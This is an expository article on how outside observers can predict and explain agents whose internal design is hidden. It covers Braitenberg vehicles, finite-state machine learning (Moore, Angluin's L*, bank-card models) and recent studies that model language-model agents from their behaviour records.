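# Explaining and Predicting Agents Whose Design Cannot Be Inspected

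## Agents whose workings cannot be read

An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Rats, people, robot vacuum cleaners and chess programs are all agents. The easiest way to predict what an agent will do is to know how it works. The engineer who built a robot vacuum cleaner can predict what it will do at the top of the stairs because she gave it a sensor to detect drops. For many agents, observers lack this knowledge. A biologist has no blueprint of the rat, and a firm that bargains with another firm's software sees the bids but not the code. Biologists, psychologists, roboticists and AI researchers have all had to ask how much an outsider can learn about such agents, and by what methods.

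The observer is an outsider, either a person or another machine, who sees an agent's inputs and actions and wants to predict or explain them. The observer lacks the agent's design, meaning an account of its parts, what each part is for and how they produce its actions. A policy contains less than a design. It is the rule, written or not, that maps an agent's situation to its action. For example, "Brake when the car ahead brakes" states part of a driver's policy but leaves out the driver's eyes, nerves and feet. Two agents can follow the same policy and have nothing in common inside, which is a large part of the observer's difficulty.

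An agent is non-transparent to an observer who cannot see its design, or who cannot understand its mechanism even when shown it. Transparency therefore depends on both the agent and the observer. For example, a vacuum cleaner is transparent to its engineer but not to a cat.

### Three kinds of non-transparency

Sometimes someone knows an agent's design but withholds it. *Understanding Behaviour from the Ground Up* (Motz, Goldstein and Smith, 2012) describes a psychology course that began a unit this way. The teachers let a small robot called SAM loose in an arena with a floodlight and some boxes, told the students nothing about its program, and asked them to call out what it was doing. The students described it as frustrated, exploring, confused, happy and afraid of the dark. In the next lecture the teachers revealed the program, which consisted of three rules linking touch and light sensors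 to motors. Users of commercial software are in the same position as the students before the program was revealed. Someone else has the design, and a leak or a court order would let users read it.

Some agents have no written design that could be leaked. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined such a case in *Vehicles* (1984), a short book about a series of toy machines. At one stage, as Shalizi recounts in *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, people pick up machines running about a laboratory and copy them sloppily. Machines that wreck themselves or wander out of the room are no longer copied. Copying errors that help machines survive accumulate, and eventually produce machines that work well although no one designed them. Animals came about in roughly this way. Trained neural networks also develop workings that no one designed, though by a different route.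 Programmers write the training procedure, and the procedure sets the network's numbers.

Some mechanisms are open to inspection but still hard to understand. Anyone who has a neural network's file can carry out every step of the arithmetic that turns an input into an output, but this doesn't show what any part of the network contributes to the result. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, borrows the phrase "mathematical glass box" for this and separates three grades of access. A system is tractable if all its operations are computable, intelligible if an expert can inspect it piece by piece, and fathomable if a person can understand the whole of it at once. A simple linear regression is all three, a long list of rules is tractable and intelligible, and a deep network is only tractable. Zerilli says the same of human beings. Researchers have worked on this problem since the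 1980s, for instance by deliberately damaging networks to see what changes, but they get only partial answers.

A single system can have all of these problems. Outsiders cannot inspect a neural network on a competitor's servers, nobody designed it in detail, and it would still be hard to understand even if the competitor published all its weights.

### Braitenberg's vehicles

Braitenberg was a brain anatomist. Negrello (2013) writes in *Valentino Braitenberg* that for an anatomist it is a truism that function derives from structure, and that the struggle lies in inferring one from the other. Braitenberg's simplest toy machines make this problem easy to study, because their design can be described in a sentence and a reader can compare it with what an onlooker would guess.

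Vehicle 2 has a light sensor at each front corner and two rear wheels, each driven by its own motor. Each sensor is wired to one motor, which runs faster when the sensor receives more light. *From Bricks to Brains* (Dawson, 2010) gives instructions for building one from LEGO. The program only reads each light sensor on a scale from 0 (darkness) to 100 (the brightest light) and runs the connected motor at that percentage of full speed. The only remaining choice is whether to connect each sensor to the motor on its own side or the opposite side.

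Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor reads 60 and the right sensor 40. With straight wiring, the left wheel runs at 60% and the right wheel at 40%, so the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp. Both readings drop as it leaves the light, and it slows down. With crossed wiring, the right wheel runs at 60% and the left wheel at 40%, so the vehicle turns left, towards the lamp. Both readings rise as it approaches, and it speeds up until it hits the lamp.

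The algebra is short. Write *s*L and *s*R for the two readings, *k* for the speed each unit of light adds, and *w* for the distance between the wheels. A two-wheeled vehicle turns left at a rate equal to the right wheel's speed minus the left wheel's, divided by *w*. That gives:

- straight wiring: *k*(*s*R − *s*L)/*w*
- crossed wiring: *k*(*s*L − *s*R)/*w*

Forward speed is *k*(*s*L + *s*R)/2 in both cases. Swapping two plugs flips one sign.

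Braitenberg predicted that people would call the straight-wired vehicle a coward and the crossed one aggressive, in a passage quoted on a University of Sussex teaching page. The labels are easy to understand, because the first vehicle speeds up near a lamp and slows down only in the dark, while the second speeds toward the lamp. *Planet Braitenberg* (Smart, 2020), which simulates the vehicles in a video-game engine, shows their trails side by side, one bending away from the light and the other toward it. Braitenberg then reversed the effect of the light, so that it slowed the motors. With this change, the straight-wired vehicle comes to rest facing the lamp, and he said it loves the lamp. He called the crossed one an explorer, because it comes to rest facing away and tends to leave for another light.

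### Predicting and explaining

Predicting an agent means saying in advance what it will do in a given situation. Explaining an action means identifying what caused it, well enough to say what would have changed it. For example, an observer might predict that a wheeled robot will turn right. The observer could explain the turn by saying that a lamp is on the robot's left and its left sensor drives its left wheel, so it would have turned left if the connections between sensors and wheels had been swapped.

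Predictions also differ in the range of conditions they cover. An observer might watch the straight-wired vehicle for an hour, always with lamps off to one side, and conclude that it turns away from lamps. That fits every case so far, but if a lamp is dead ahead, the two sensors read the same, the wheels run at the same speed, and the vehicle drives straight into the lamp. Dawson reports a stranger case, in which a robot has crossed wiring and sensors angled so that their fields of view overlap. It avoids lights when they are far away and drives at them when they are near. An observer who had seen it only with distant lights could have predicted its behavior correctly every time and would still wrongly expect it to avoid near ones.

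The course run by Motz and colleagues produced the same effect by changing the environment. Student teams built robots with different bodies but the same program and entered them in a contest to collect ping-pong balls. The faster robots generally won on an empty floor, but the slower, more manoeuvrable ones did better after the teachers added heavy boxes, some wrapped in reflective foil. Being able to predict what an agent will do in familiar situations does not mean being able to predict what it will do in new ones.

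An observer can predict an agent's behavior without being able to explain it. *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering* (Marom, Meir, Braun and colleagues, 2009) shows this with a Vehicle 2 whose control loop includes a network of cultured cortical neurons. Each of the robot's two ultrasonic eyes stimulates a different site in the network. A program records the order in which eight of the neurons first fire, infers from this which eye has the nearer obstacle, and commands a motor accordingly. The robot ran for 1,500 seconds and avoided every obstacle.

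The team then played the part of a physiologist who thinks that what matters is how many times the whole network fires from moment to moment, regardless of which neurons fire. They trained a statistical classifier on 80% of the recordings, using only those counts, and tested it on the rest. It named the correct eye about 90% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. Since the robot's turn depends on which eye it is, the theory predicts the turns nearly as well. But the team knew the theory was false, because they had built the machine to use the firing order and ignore the counts. If someone scrambled the order and left the counts alone, the physiologist would expect no change, but the robot would start hitting walls.

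One reviewer, Ehud Ahissar, suggested that a well-chosen experiment could eliminate the weaker theory. Marom and colleagues accept this for a machine with one known design but doubt it for brains, which may have no single design principle and where different models might work better under different conditions.

Vehicle 1, which has one sensor and one motor, illustrates the opposite case, explanation without exact prediction. It drives straight ahead, and goes faster where there is more of whatever it senses. On a real floor, uneven friction keeps pushing it off course, so over time it follows a complicated path. One sentence is enough to explain that path completely, but predicting it requires a map of every rough patch on the floor.

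Sometimes a machine's own workings make it hard to predict. One of Braitenberg's later vehicles has a circuit that makes all its elements harder to excite as total activity rises, which keeps the activity from growing out of control. Shalizi points out that such a circuit can make behaviour chaotic, in the technical sense that two runs from almost the same starting state drift apart until they no longer resemble each other. The builder of a chaotic vehicle could explain every step afterwards, and explain why long-range forecasts fail, but could not predict its behaviour far ahead.

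### Why inventing is easier than inferring

Braitenberg drew from his machines the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention, which says that it is harder to infer a machine's workings from its behaviour than to derive its behaviour from its wiring. The derivation is direct, as in the two lines of algebra above, whereas the inference requires a search among all the sensors, wires and programs that might have produced the behaviour.

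Dawson illustrates the difficulty of inferring a mechanism from behavior with a tangled line drawn by a pen attached to a moving robot. An analyst could reproduce the line with a program that tells the robot how far to move, when to turn and when to lower the pen. The program would be long, and it would attribute every twist to the robot. But the robot was a Vehicle 2 following a light, and the line twisted because someone was moving the light.

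The law needs two qualifications. First, building a machine and seeing what it does may be easy, but building one that does what its maker wants is often hard. One of Dawson's students put a lamp on the back of one Vehicle 2 so that another would follow it in convoy. The convoy never formed, even after she made better lamps and battery packs. The robots were affecting each other in complicated ways, but she didn't notice until an outsider pointed it out. Second, a successful invention doesn't establish how nature does the same job. Smart quotes the researchers Marco Mirolli and Domenico Parisi, who說 that a built system that reproduces a phenomenon supplies a candidate explanation, since the real thing may work on other principles.

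That caution follows from Braitenberg's second claim. Many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so it is "actually impossible in theory" to identify the hidden one exactly without opening the box (quoted from the book in Swarthmore College's *Lab 4*, 2007). The next section covers the proofs, but the vehicles provide an example. Suppose a vehicle has straight wires and motors that light slows, so that each wheel's speed is a constant minus *k* times its sensor's reading. It turns left at the rate *k*(*s*L − *s*R)/*w*, the same rate as a vehicle with crossed wires and motors that light speeds up. An observer who measured only how sharply each vehicle turned could not tell the first, the lover, from the second, the aggressor. Timing them would distinguish the two, because the lover slows near the lamp and the aggressor speeds up. Timing would not reveal, however, that Dawson's robot uses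 a 32-bit processor for a job that simple hardware could do just as well.

Braitenberg's third claim is that people who analyse a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity. For a Swarthmore College homework assignment, students had to show three people a group of robots that all ran the same light-seeking program, two of them with bulbs on their backs, and record whether the onlookers imagined more elaborate controls than the robots had. The reactions to SAM support the claim less than they seem to, because SAM had large false eyes that served only to make it look like a creature, and a student who calls a robot "afraid" has not said how complicated she thinks it is. The teams' own robots are better evidence. Some looked smart and others dumb, as if they had different brains, but they all ran the same program and differed in how they moved and where their sensors sat.

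None of this justifies assuming that the simplest explanation is the true one. Marom and colleagues see no reason to expect in advance that evolved systems will favour simple solutions, and a network with millions of learned numbers may be as complicated as it looks.

An observer who has no usable design for an agent can still explain or predict its behaviour in several ways. The observer can record what the agent perceived and did, then fit a behavioural model that imitates its policy. The observer can also credit the agent with beliefs and goals and expect it to do whatever serves those goals, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. A more mathematical approach is to describe the agent as a state that changes over time by a fixed law, as a physicist describes a pendulum. People who build agents can store the goals, beliefs or plans in a form that others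 can read, and make the agent act on them. If the agent can talk, the observer can ask it why it acted as it did.

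## What can be learned from a closed system by testing it

Braitenberg's claim that no outsider can identify a hidden mechanism with certainty has an older mathematical counterpart. In 1956 Edward F. Moore asked what a person could learn about an unknown machine by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs. He limited the question to machines simple enough to prove things about.

### States and experiments

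Pulling a lamp's string turns the lamp on one time and off the next. *Experiments with Finite State Machines* (Saranakomana, 1975) uses this example to show that an output can depend on a machine's internal condition, called its state, as well as on the latest input. A finite-state machine has a limited number of states, inputs and outputs. One rule gives the next state for each combination of state and input, and another gives the output. In a Moore machine, the output depends only on the current state (Giantamidis and Tripakis, 2016, *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces*).

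Imagine a sealed box with a lamp and two buttons, left and right. It has four states:

| State | Lamp | Next state after left | Next state after right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | D | C |
| B | off | A | C |
| C | off | D | D |
| D | on | B | B |

If the box is in state B and someone presses left, left, right, it goes to A, then D, then back to B. The lamp is off at first, comes on after the second press, and goes off after the third. Someone who has the table and knows the current state can predict how the box will respond to any sequence of presses.

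An experiment consists of feeding in a sequence of inputs and recording the outputs. Two states are indistinguishable, or equivalent, if every possible sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. No two states of the box are equivalent. The lamp is on only in D. Pressing left turns it on from A and C but not from B, and pressing right distinguishes A from C.

### Different machines with the same behaviour

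Some machines have more states than their behaviour requires. Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996), in *Deterministic Automata*, give about the simplest case. One machine has two states, both with output 0, and never leaves the state it starts in. Another has a single state with output 0, and no experiment can tell the two machines apart.

Anyone who has a machine's table can find its redundant states by sorting. Saranakomana does this for a machine with nine states and three inputs, whose outputs depend on both state and input. States that give the same outputs go in the same group, which produces two groups. A group then splits if the same input takes its members to different groups. State 9 separates first, then state 6, and then states 5 and 7 together. No group splits after that, which leaves five groups, and a machine with one state per group behaves exactly like the original.

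Calude and colleagues prove that the smallest machine with a given behaviour is unique, apart from the names of its states. Even an observer who ran every possible experiment would therefore learn only this smallest machine. That is enough for prediction, because it behaves exactly as the real machine does, but it is less satisfactory for explanation, because the experiments can't show how many states the real machine has or whether it is made of gears or neurons.

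Whether two machines count as equivalent also depends on what the observer can measure. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) describes an observer whose only instrument is a Geiger counter. A small cobalt source one metre away gives a reading of 3, and so does a caesium source four times as strong at two metres, so the observer cannot tell them apart. A second instrument might distinguish them, as timing distinguishes Braitenberg's lover from his aggressor.

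### Finding the starting state

Moore proved that a machine's states can all be distinguishable from one another even though no experiment is sure to reveal which one it started in. The lamp box is such a machine. Suppose the lamp is off, so the box is in A, B or C. Pressing left sends both A and C to D, after which nothing can show which of the two it started in. Pressing right sends both A and B to C, so those two can no longer be told apart. Any first press therefore makes A indistinguishable from one of the other candidates, and if the box started in A, the observer can never prove it.

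An observer with two copies of the box in the same starting state can identify that state by pressing left on one and right on the other. If the boxes started in A, only the lamp on the box where the observer pressed left comes on. If they started in B, neither lamp comes on, and if they started in C, both do. A single box would also be enough if it had a reset button that returned it to its starting state.

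The machine's current state is easier to find. One press of the left button is enough for the lamp box. If the lamp was off and comes on, the box is now in D. If it was off and stays off, the box is in A, and if it was on and goes off, the box is in B. Saranakomana calls this a homing experiment and notes that every machine without redundant states allows one. Prediction requires only the current state, so an observer who has the table can predict the box's behavior perfectly without learning which state it started in.

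### When the number of states is unknown

So far the observer has had the machine's table, but an observer of a closed system has the harder task of working it out. Moore's second theorem shows that for any machine and any experiment on it, there are other machines that would have produced the same results but that some further experiment would tell apart from it. Fields concludes from this that observations can establish only a minimum number of states for a machine.

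No procedure can identify every machine when the number of states is unknown. Suppose there were such a procedure, and it was run on a machine M. At some point it must stop and name M. Let *L* be the most inputs it gives M without a reset. A second machine could copy M for the first *L* inputs after every reset and then behave differently. It would need only M's states and a counter up to *L*, so it would still be a finite-state machine. The procedure would get the same outputs from this machine as from M, so it would stop at the same point and wrongly name M.

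The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Automata, experiments with* states the same result but adds that observers can identify a large share of such machines. Fields also stresses that, under the theorem, anyone can still build a model and test it further, but cannot claim that the model is complete.

An observer could identify a machine by testing it if they can reset it and know an upper limit on its number of states. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, any two distinguishable states of a machine with *r* states can be separated by some sequence of at most *r* − 1 inputs. Two candidate machines with *r* states each can be treated as one machine with 2*r* states, so at most 2*r* − 1 inputs will separate them. The observer could therefore try every sequence of that length, though there may be too many for this to be practical.

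### The combination lock

Suppose a lock has ten digit keys and a reset key, and its red light turns green only when someone enters the right six-digit code. The lock needs eight states: one for each number of correct digits entered so far, from zero to six, and one for any entry containing a wrong digit. An observer who knows all this may still have to try a million codes, because each failure rules out only one. At one code per second, the search could take eleven and a half days. A lock with a ten-digit code needs only four more states, but the search could take more than 300 years.

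The same lock could be part of a machine that otherwise behaves normally, such as a calculator that gives correct answers until someone types one particular six-digit number. An observer who tries 1,000 different six-digit numbers has a 0.1% chance of hitting the right one, and if none of them is the right one, the calculator would look perfectly reliable.

If 1,000 randomly chosen inputs all produce normal behaviour, the observer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of inputs produce anything else. But if there are a million possible inputs, nearly 3,000 of them could still produce abnormal behaviour, and one is enough to make a prediction of normal behaviour wrong. An input that is rare in random testing may also be common in use. Someone who knows the input can enter it deliberately every time, and a change in the environment can make it common without anyone intending it.

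### Angluin's algorithm

The lock shows how hard a machine can be to learn by trial and error alone. Angluin (1987) showed in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* that the task becomes much easier if the learner can also have a complete model checked. Her algorithm, L*, uses two kinds of question, both answered by an imagined teacher who knows the machine. In a membership query, the learner asks what the machine outputs after a given sequence of inputs. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete model and asks whether it is right. The teacher either confirms the model or gives a counterexample, which is a sequence of inputs on which the model and the machine differ.

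*Model Learning* (D'Souza, 2020) works through a small example that can be pictured as a sealed box with two buttons, *a* and *b*, and a light that is on when the numbers of *a* presses and *b* presses are both even. The learner isn't given this rule. It keeps a table with a row for each sequence of presses it has tried and a column for each follow-up test, and treats rows with different results as different states.

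1. The light is on at the start, and off after *a* or after *b*. The learner therefore needs at least two states, "on" and "off". It asks about *aa* (on) and *ab* (off), and proposes a two-state model in which *a* switches the light back on but *b* leaves it off. The teacher replies with the counterexample *bb*, after which the real light is on.
2. The learner adds *bb* to the table and asks about some longer sequences. It has been treating *a* and *b* as leading to the same state, because the light is off after both. But pressing *a* again turns the light on in one case and not in the other, so they must be different states. "Then press *a*" becomes a new column, and the learner proposes a model with three states. The teacher replies with *abb*. The model has the light on after this sequence, but the real light is off.
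3. This time *b* and *ab* turn out to be different, because pressing *b* turns the light on after *b* but not after *ab*. "Then press *b*" becomes a column, the learner proposes four states, and the teacher says yes.

The four states differ as follows:

| Presses so far | Light now | Light after another *a* | Light after another *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | on | off | off |
| *a* | off | on | off |
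| *b* | off | off | on |
| *ab* | off | off | off |

By the end, the learner has made three proposals and its full table covers 27 different sequences, counting the empty one.

The work stays manageable for larger machines. If the smallest correct model has *n* states, L* makes at most *n* equivalence queries, because every counterexample reveals at least one new state. If the longest counterexample has *m* inputs, D'Souza shows that the table's size is at most of the order of *m*²*n*² + *mn*³. The total work is polynomial in *n* and *m*, so it grows like a fixed power of them, whereas the search for the lock's code grows tenfold with each extra state.

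L* is fast even on the lock because the teacher finds the code for the learner. If the learner starts with short sequences, the light is red after all of them, so it first proposes a machine with one state whose light is always red. The teacher must then reply with a counterexample, and any counterexample contains the code.

### Testing without a teacher

There is no teacher to answer equivalence queries about a closed system, so in practice the observer runs a batch of tests instead and accepts the model if it agrees with the machine on all of them.

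Aarts, de Ruiter and Poll, in *Formal models of bank cards for free*, did this with debit and credit cards from the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the UK. They connected an ordinary card reader to LearnLib, a software library with a version of L*, and gave it a choice of 15 commands, such as selecting an application, checking the PIN or requesting approval of a payment. They replaced each equivalence query with 1,000 random sequences of 10 to 50 commands. They also used a more systematic method to look for at least one state that the random tests had missed. LearnLib needed between 855 and 1,695 membership queries per card and produced models with four to eight states.

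The models were small enough to draw on a page and read. On the Dutch cards, the application for shops and cash machines would carry out a transaction without checking the PIN itself, which makes sense because the terminal can check it with the bank. The internet-banking application required the PIN first. Each application had the same model on every Dutch bank card, and Aarts and colleagues guess that one vendor wrote them all.

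They wanted such models because ordinary compliance tests check whether a card does everything it should, and a card can pass them but still be insecure because it does something extra. L* is useful because it tries commands in orders that no standard calls for, and an unexpected route through the card's states shows up in the diagram. But random tests are unlikely to find an extra function that requires a long, exact sequence. A thousand random attempts at the six-digit lock would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the code.

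In *Automated Reverse Engineering using Lego®*, Chalupar, Peherstorfer and colleagues (2014) applied the method to the e.dentifier2, a hand-held smartcard reader that customers of a Dutch bank use for internet banking (Radboud University, *ABN AMRO e.dentifier2*). They could operate the device only by pressing its keys. A Lego robot did this while a computer chose what to press next. The resulting model had four states and exposed a security flaw. The model of an updated version had three states, and the flaw was gone. People had already found the flaw by hand, so the experiment showed that an automatic procedure could rediscover a real fault, a slightly weaker result than finding an unknown one.

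According to *Learnlib 10 Years Later* (2025), Angluin's division into two kinds of query is still the usual one. The substitute for the teacher is still a research problem, and Radboud University lists papers from 2024 and 2025 on making the test batches smaller and on what they can guarantee. A batch can be a complete test if the observer assumes that the real machine has at most a few more states than the model. But in the worst case, each extra state the observer allows for multiplies the number of tests by the number of possible inputs. With the bank cards' 15 commands, allowing for three extra states would then take about 3,400 times as many tests as allowing for none.

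### Watching, testing and resetting

L* is an active method because the learner chooses the inputs. A passive observer has only recordings of what the machine happened to receive and do. Giantamidis and Tripakis study this case because queries are often impossible in practice. Their best algorithm, MooreMI, starts with a branching tree of the recorded sequences and merges states where the recordings allow it. They prove that it finds the right machine if the recordings contain enough information to reconstruct it. The observer usually cannot know whether they do, and cannot fill a gap by trying the missing input. The computation can also be harder. E. Mark Gold showed that finding the smallest machine that fits a given set of examples is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

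Watching a system in use can reveal some behaviour faster than testing it. Someone who sees a lock's owner enter a six-digit code learns it in six key presses, while a tester may need a million attempts to find it. Recordings of normal use are a good source for behaviour that is rare among all possible inputs but common in practice, though they show little about how the system responds to inputs its users have not yet had reason to try.

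Active testing also depends on whether the observer can undo a test. L* assumes that every membership query begins from the same starting state, so the observer must be able to reset the machine. Some later algorithms don't need a reset because they use homing sequences to work out which state the machine has ended up in. This approach fails if a test does something irreversible. Aarts and colleagues never entered a wrong PIN, because a few wrong guesses would have permanently blocked the card, so their models don't include how the cards respond to a wrong PIN. They point out that the issuing bank could run those tests, since it may be able to reset the PIN.

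Animals and people cannot be returned to an earlier state. Going through a maze changes a rat, so an experimenter who wants to try both the left and the right turn on a first visit needs two rats. The two will differ at least slightly, whereas Moore's theory assumes exact copies.

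## Models fitted to observed behaviour

An observer who cannot reset an agent or choose its inputs may still have a record of what the agent perceived and did. A behavioural model, at its simplest a table of counts, uses that record to predict the agent's behaviour without assuming anything about what the agent wants.

### Counting cases

Suppose someone watches a warehouse robot for a week. Each time it finishes a job, she notes whether its battery is low, whether a charger is near, and whether it goes to charge.

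| Battery | Charger | Cases | Went to charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | near | 20 | 18 |
| low | far | 6 | 3 |
| high | near | 50 | 1 |
| high | far | 0 | no data |

When the battery is low and a charger is near, she should expect the robot to charge about 90% of the time. This estimate comes from only twenty cases. If they are independent and the robot's habits don't change, a standard 95% interval for the long-run rate runs from about 70% to 97%. For the second row it runs from about 19% to 81%, which is too wide to be much use for prediction. She has no observations for the last row. She could guess that it resembles the third row, but her counts can't confirm that.

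The two exceptions in the first row may have a cause that she didn't write down, such as another robot using the charger both times. If so, adding a column for "charger free" would split the row into 18 charges out of 18 when the charger was free and none out of 2 when it wasn't. But every yes-or-no column doubles the number of rows. Ten columns make 1,024 rows and twenty make more than a million, nearly all of them empty. So in practice people replace the table with a statistical model that makes similar predictions for similar situations. The model can make predictions for the empty rows, but they are only as good as its measure of similarity.

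A table also omits anything the agent remembers, unless a column records it. For example, a robot that never charges twice in an hour would look erratic in this table.

### When similar cases differ

Each row of a table treats many slightly different cases as one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) measured how much variation this can hide. It tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

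The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. The gap between the lenient and strict scores was 80 percentage points for the least consistent of the 18 models.

So one right answer about the mugs shows that the model can count objects in a picture, but not that it will next time. Small error rates also compound. If an agent is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time, and a hundred in a row less than 5% of the time.

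Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a row labelled "easy questions" would average over tasks with very different error rates. The exam exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. This way of choosing questions doesn't explain the gap between the single-try and strict scores, since both come from the same exam.

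### Predicting an unfamiliar agent

An observer may need to predict an agent before seeing it often enough to fill a table of its behaviour. Records of other agents can help. In classical opponent modelling, the observer starts with a library of possible agent types and updates the probability of each type after every action the agent takes. *Autonomous agents modelling other agents* (2018), by Stefano Albrecht and Peter Stone, surveys these methods.

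Suppose the library holds two types of robot. One charges in 90% of low-battery cases and the other in 30%, and the observer thinks them equally likely at first. Each time the robot charges, the odds in favour of the first type triple, because 90% is three times 30%. After one charge the probability of the first type is 75%, and after three in a row it is 96%, so the observer can be fairly confident of the type without a long record. But a robot that charges only at night belongs to neither type, and the calculation will still tend to give one of them a high probability.

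In *Machine theory of mind* (2018), Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a neural network to predict other agents directly from records of their behaviour, without a hand-written library of agent types. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart write in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (2026) that both kinds of method assume a new agent comes from a known set of types or from a population like the one in the training data. They tried to predict agents that differed from the training population.

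The agents were programs built on large language models, and they played two games while exchanging written messages. In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, and in many games they get less the longer they take to agree. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller haggle over one item, and each may not know what the item is worth to the other. The task was to predict whether an agent would accept the current offer and what it would offer next. The predictor's only inputs were public information and 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 complete earlier games by the same agent.

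The training data came from a tournament among agents that had the same instructions but ran on 13 different language models. The 91 test agents came from a student competition in December 2025. They all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or its lighter version, and differed mostly in the prompts, control programs and fixed rules their teams had given them.

Shapira and colleagues turned each decision into a row of a table and gave the table to TabPFN, a ready-trained model that predicts a missing entry from labelled rows. It received up to 3,000 decisions by the tournament agents, together with the few games by the agent in question. Each row held four kinds of information:

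- the state of the game, such as the round and the offers so far
- a numerical summary of the messages
- a marker showing which agent made the decision
- the internal activations of a small language model, called the Observer, that had read the game so far

The activations in the last item belong to the predictor's own equipment. The agent under study stayed closed throughout.

They compared this model with a version that lacked the Observer, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted with the current game and the agent's earlier ones. The scores below are for predicting acceptance after 16 games. Each score is the probability that the predictor rated an accepted offer as more likely to succeed than one the same agent rejected, so guessing gives 0.5.

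| Method | Bargaining | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, best version | 0.831 | 0.852 |
| Without the Observer | 0.791 | 0.803 |
| Gemini prompted directly | 0.770 | 0.785 |

Observing the individual agent mattered much more in bargaining than in negotiation. In bargaining, the best version scored only 0.67 without any earlier games by the agent, so much of its final score came from those 16 games. In negotiation, it already scored about 0.81 without them, so most of its score came from records of other agents. In one version of the model, removing the marker for who made each decision cut the bargaining score from 0.831 to 0.779, but the negotiation score only from 0.826 to 0.817.

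The Observer reduced the typical error in predicting the size of the next bargaining offer from $552 to $473 on a $10,000 split. It made no clear difference in negotiation. Direct prompting predicted bargaining offers so poorly that, for the typical agent, always guessing that agent's average offer would have been more accurate.

The supervised model's advantage over direct prompting may come partly from its data rather than its method, because it learned from thousands of decisions by other agents and the prompted model had none. The prompted model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is also well behind the best models of late 2026, which might do better with the same prompt. The supervised model works only if the observer has a relevant population of earlier agents to learn from. Shapira and colleagues list this as a limitation, and also note that their games are much simpler than real markets. Their model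 transferred successfully from one population to another, but both populations were playing the same two games.

### Recovering an automaton from an agent's records

TabPFN's predictions don't give a readable account of how an agent behaves. The finite-state machines of the previous section are easier to read, but L* relies on the same inputs producing the same outputs, and an agent built on a language model may respond differently each time. Its actions are also free text, so two runs rarely match word for word.

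Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, deal with both problems. Their method has three steps:

1. Record the agent attempting the same task many times.
2. Have a language model sort the actions and the results into categories, merge categories that mean the same thing, and then relabel every step of every run.
3. Run an algorithm called Alergia on the relabelled runs to produce a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a probability on each move from one state to the next.

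Like MooreMI in the previous section, Alergia works by merging states. Since the agent's behaviour varies, it has to decide whether two sets of frequencies are close enough to count as the same. In the version that Rafael Carrasco and José Oncina published in 1994, two states can merge only if the frequencies of each possible next step differ by less than

√(½ ln(2/*α*)) × (1/√*n*₁ + 1/√*n*₂)

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of visits to the two states and *α* sets how readily the algorithm merges. The states that follow must pass the same test.

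With few records, this rule merges states that differ. Suppose a robot charges in 18 of 20 visits to one state and in 6 of 20 visits to another. The frequencies differ by 0.60, which is below the limit of 0.61 when *α* is 0.05, so the states can merge. The resulting model would predict charging in 60% of visits to either state. With the same frequencies but 200 visits to each state, the limit falls to 0.19 and the states stay separate.

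Lopez-Miguel and colleagues applied the method to an agent that does penetration testing, which means trying to break into a computer, with permission, to find its weaknesses. They ran it 20 times on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable virtual machines and learned one Markov chain per machine. On one of the simplest machines, the chain showed that the agent exploited the weakness immediately after finding it only 30% of the time and otherwise explored further first. The chain also showed that the agent often produced a malformed command after looking up information about users. A single successful run could not have shown how common either behaviour was.

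The full chains were still too large to understand easily. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues cut one from 57 states to 7 by keeping only the shortest routes to success. They cut another from 41 states to 7 by dropping the less likely moves and merging groups of states that the agent could cycle among. Simplifying a model this much may hide details the reader needs. In the second chain, one of the merged groups absorbed a step that mattered to success, the reading of a particular file.

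They also tested whether the chains contained useful knowledge by giving weaker language models hints from them. In the most successful arrangement, a program tracked the weaker model's position in the chain and suggested one step at a time. A model with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 23 of 60 attempts, compared with 1 of 60 without help, and a model with 8 billion went from 3 successes to 17. This is good evidence that the chains had captured how to do the task, but weaker evidence about the original agent, because a chain could guide another model well and still poorly predict what the original would do on its next run. Each state also combines an action with the computer's response, so the probabilities describe the agent and the computer together.

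### Choosing the categories

Two observers who sort the same actions into different categories will get different automata. If "looks for files" and "reads a file" are one category, no amount of data will show that reading leads to success and looking doesn't. A researcher who invents categories for one agent also can't easily compare it with an agent that someone else has studied.

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a shared vocabulary called Act-ONOMY in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*. Starting from an existing theory of language agents, they drew the vocabulary from 565 sentences in which researchers described what their AI agents did. It divides actions into 10 kinds, such as planning, retrieval, executing and reflecting, then into 46 narrower kinds, and then into 120 narrower still.

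People can learn to apply the vocabulary consistently, but only with explicit rules. Two of the researchers first had a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 on the 10 main categories, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. After about 90 minutes discussing unclear definitions and writing rules for borderline cases, they scored 0.87 on the main categories and 0.72 on the 46 narrower ones. This second test used only 20 new sentences, so its figures are rough. A language model using the same rules scored 0.74 and 0.71 against one of the researchers.

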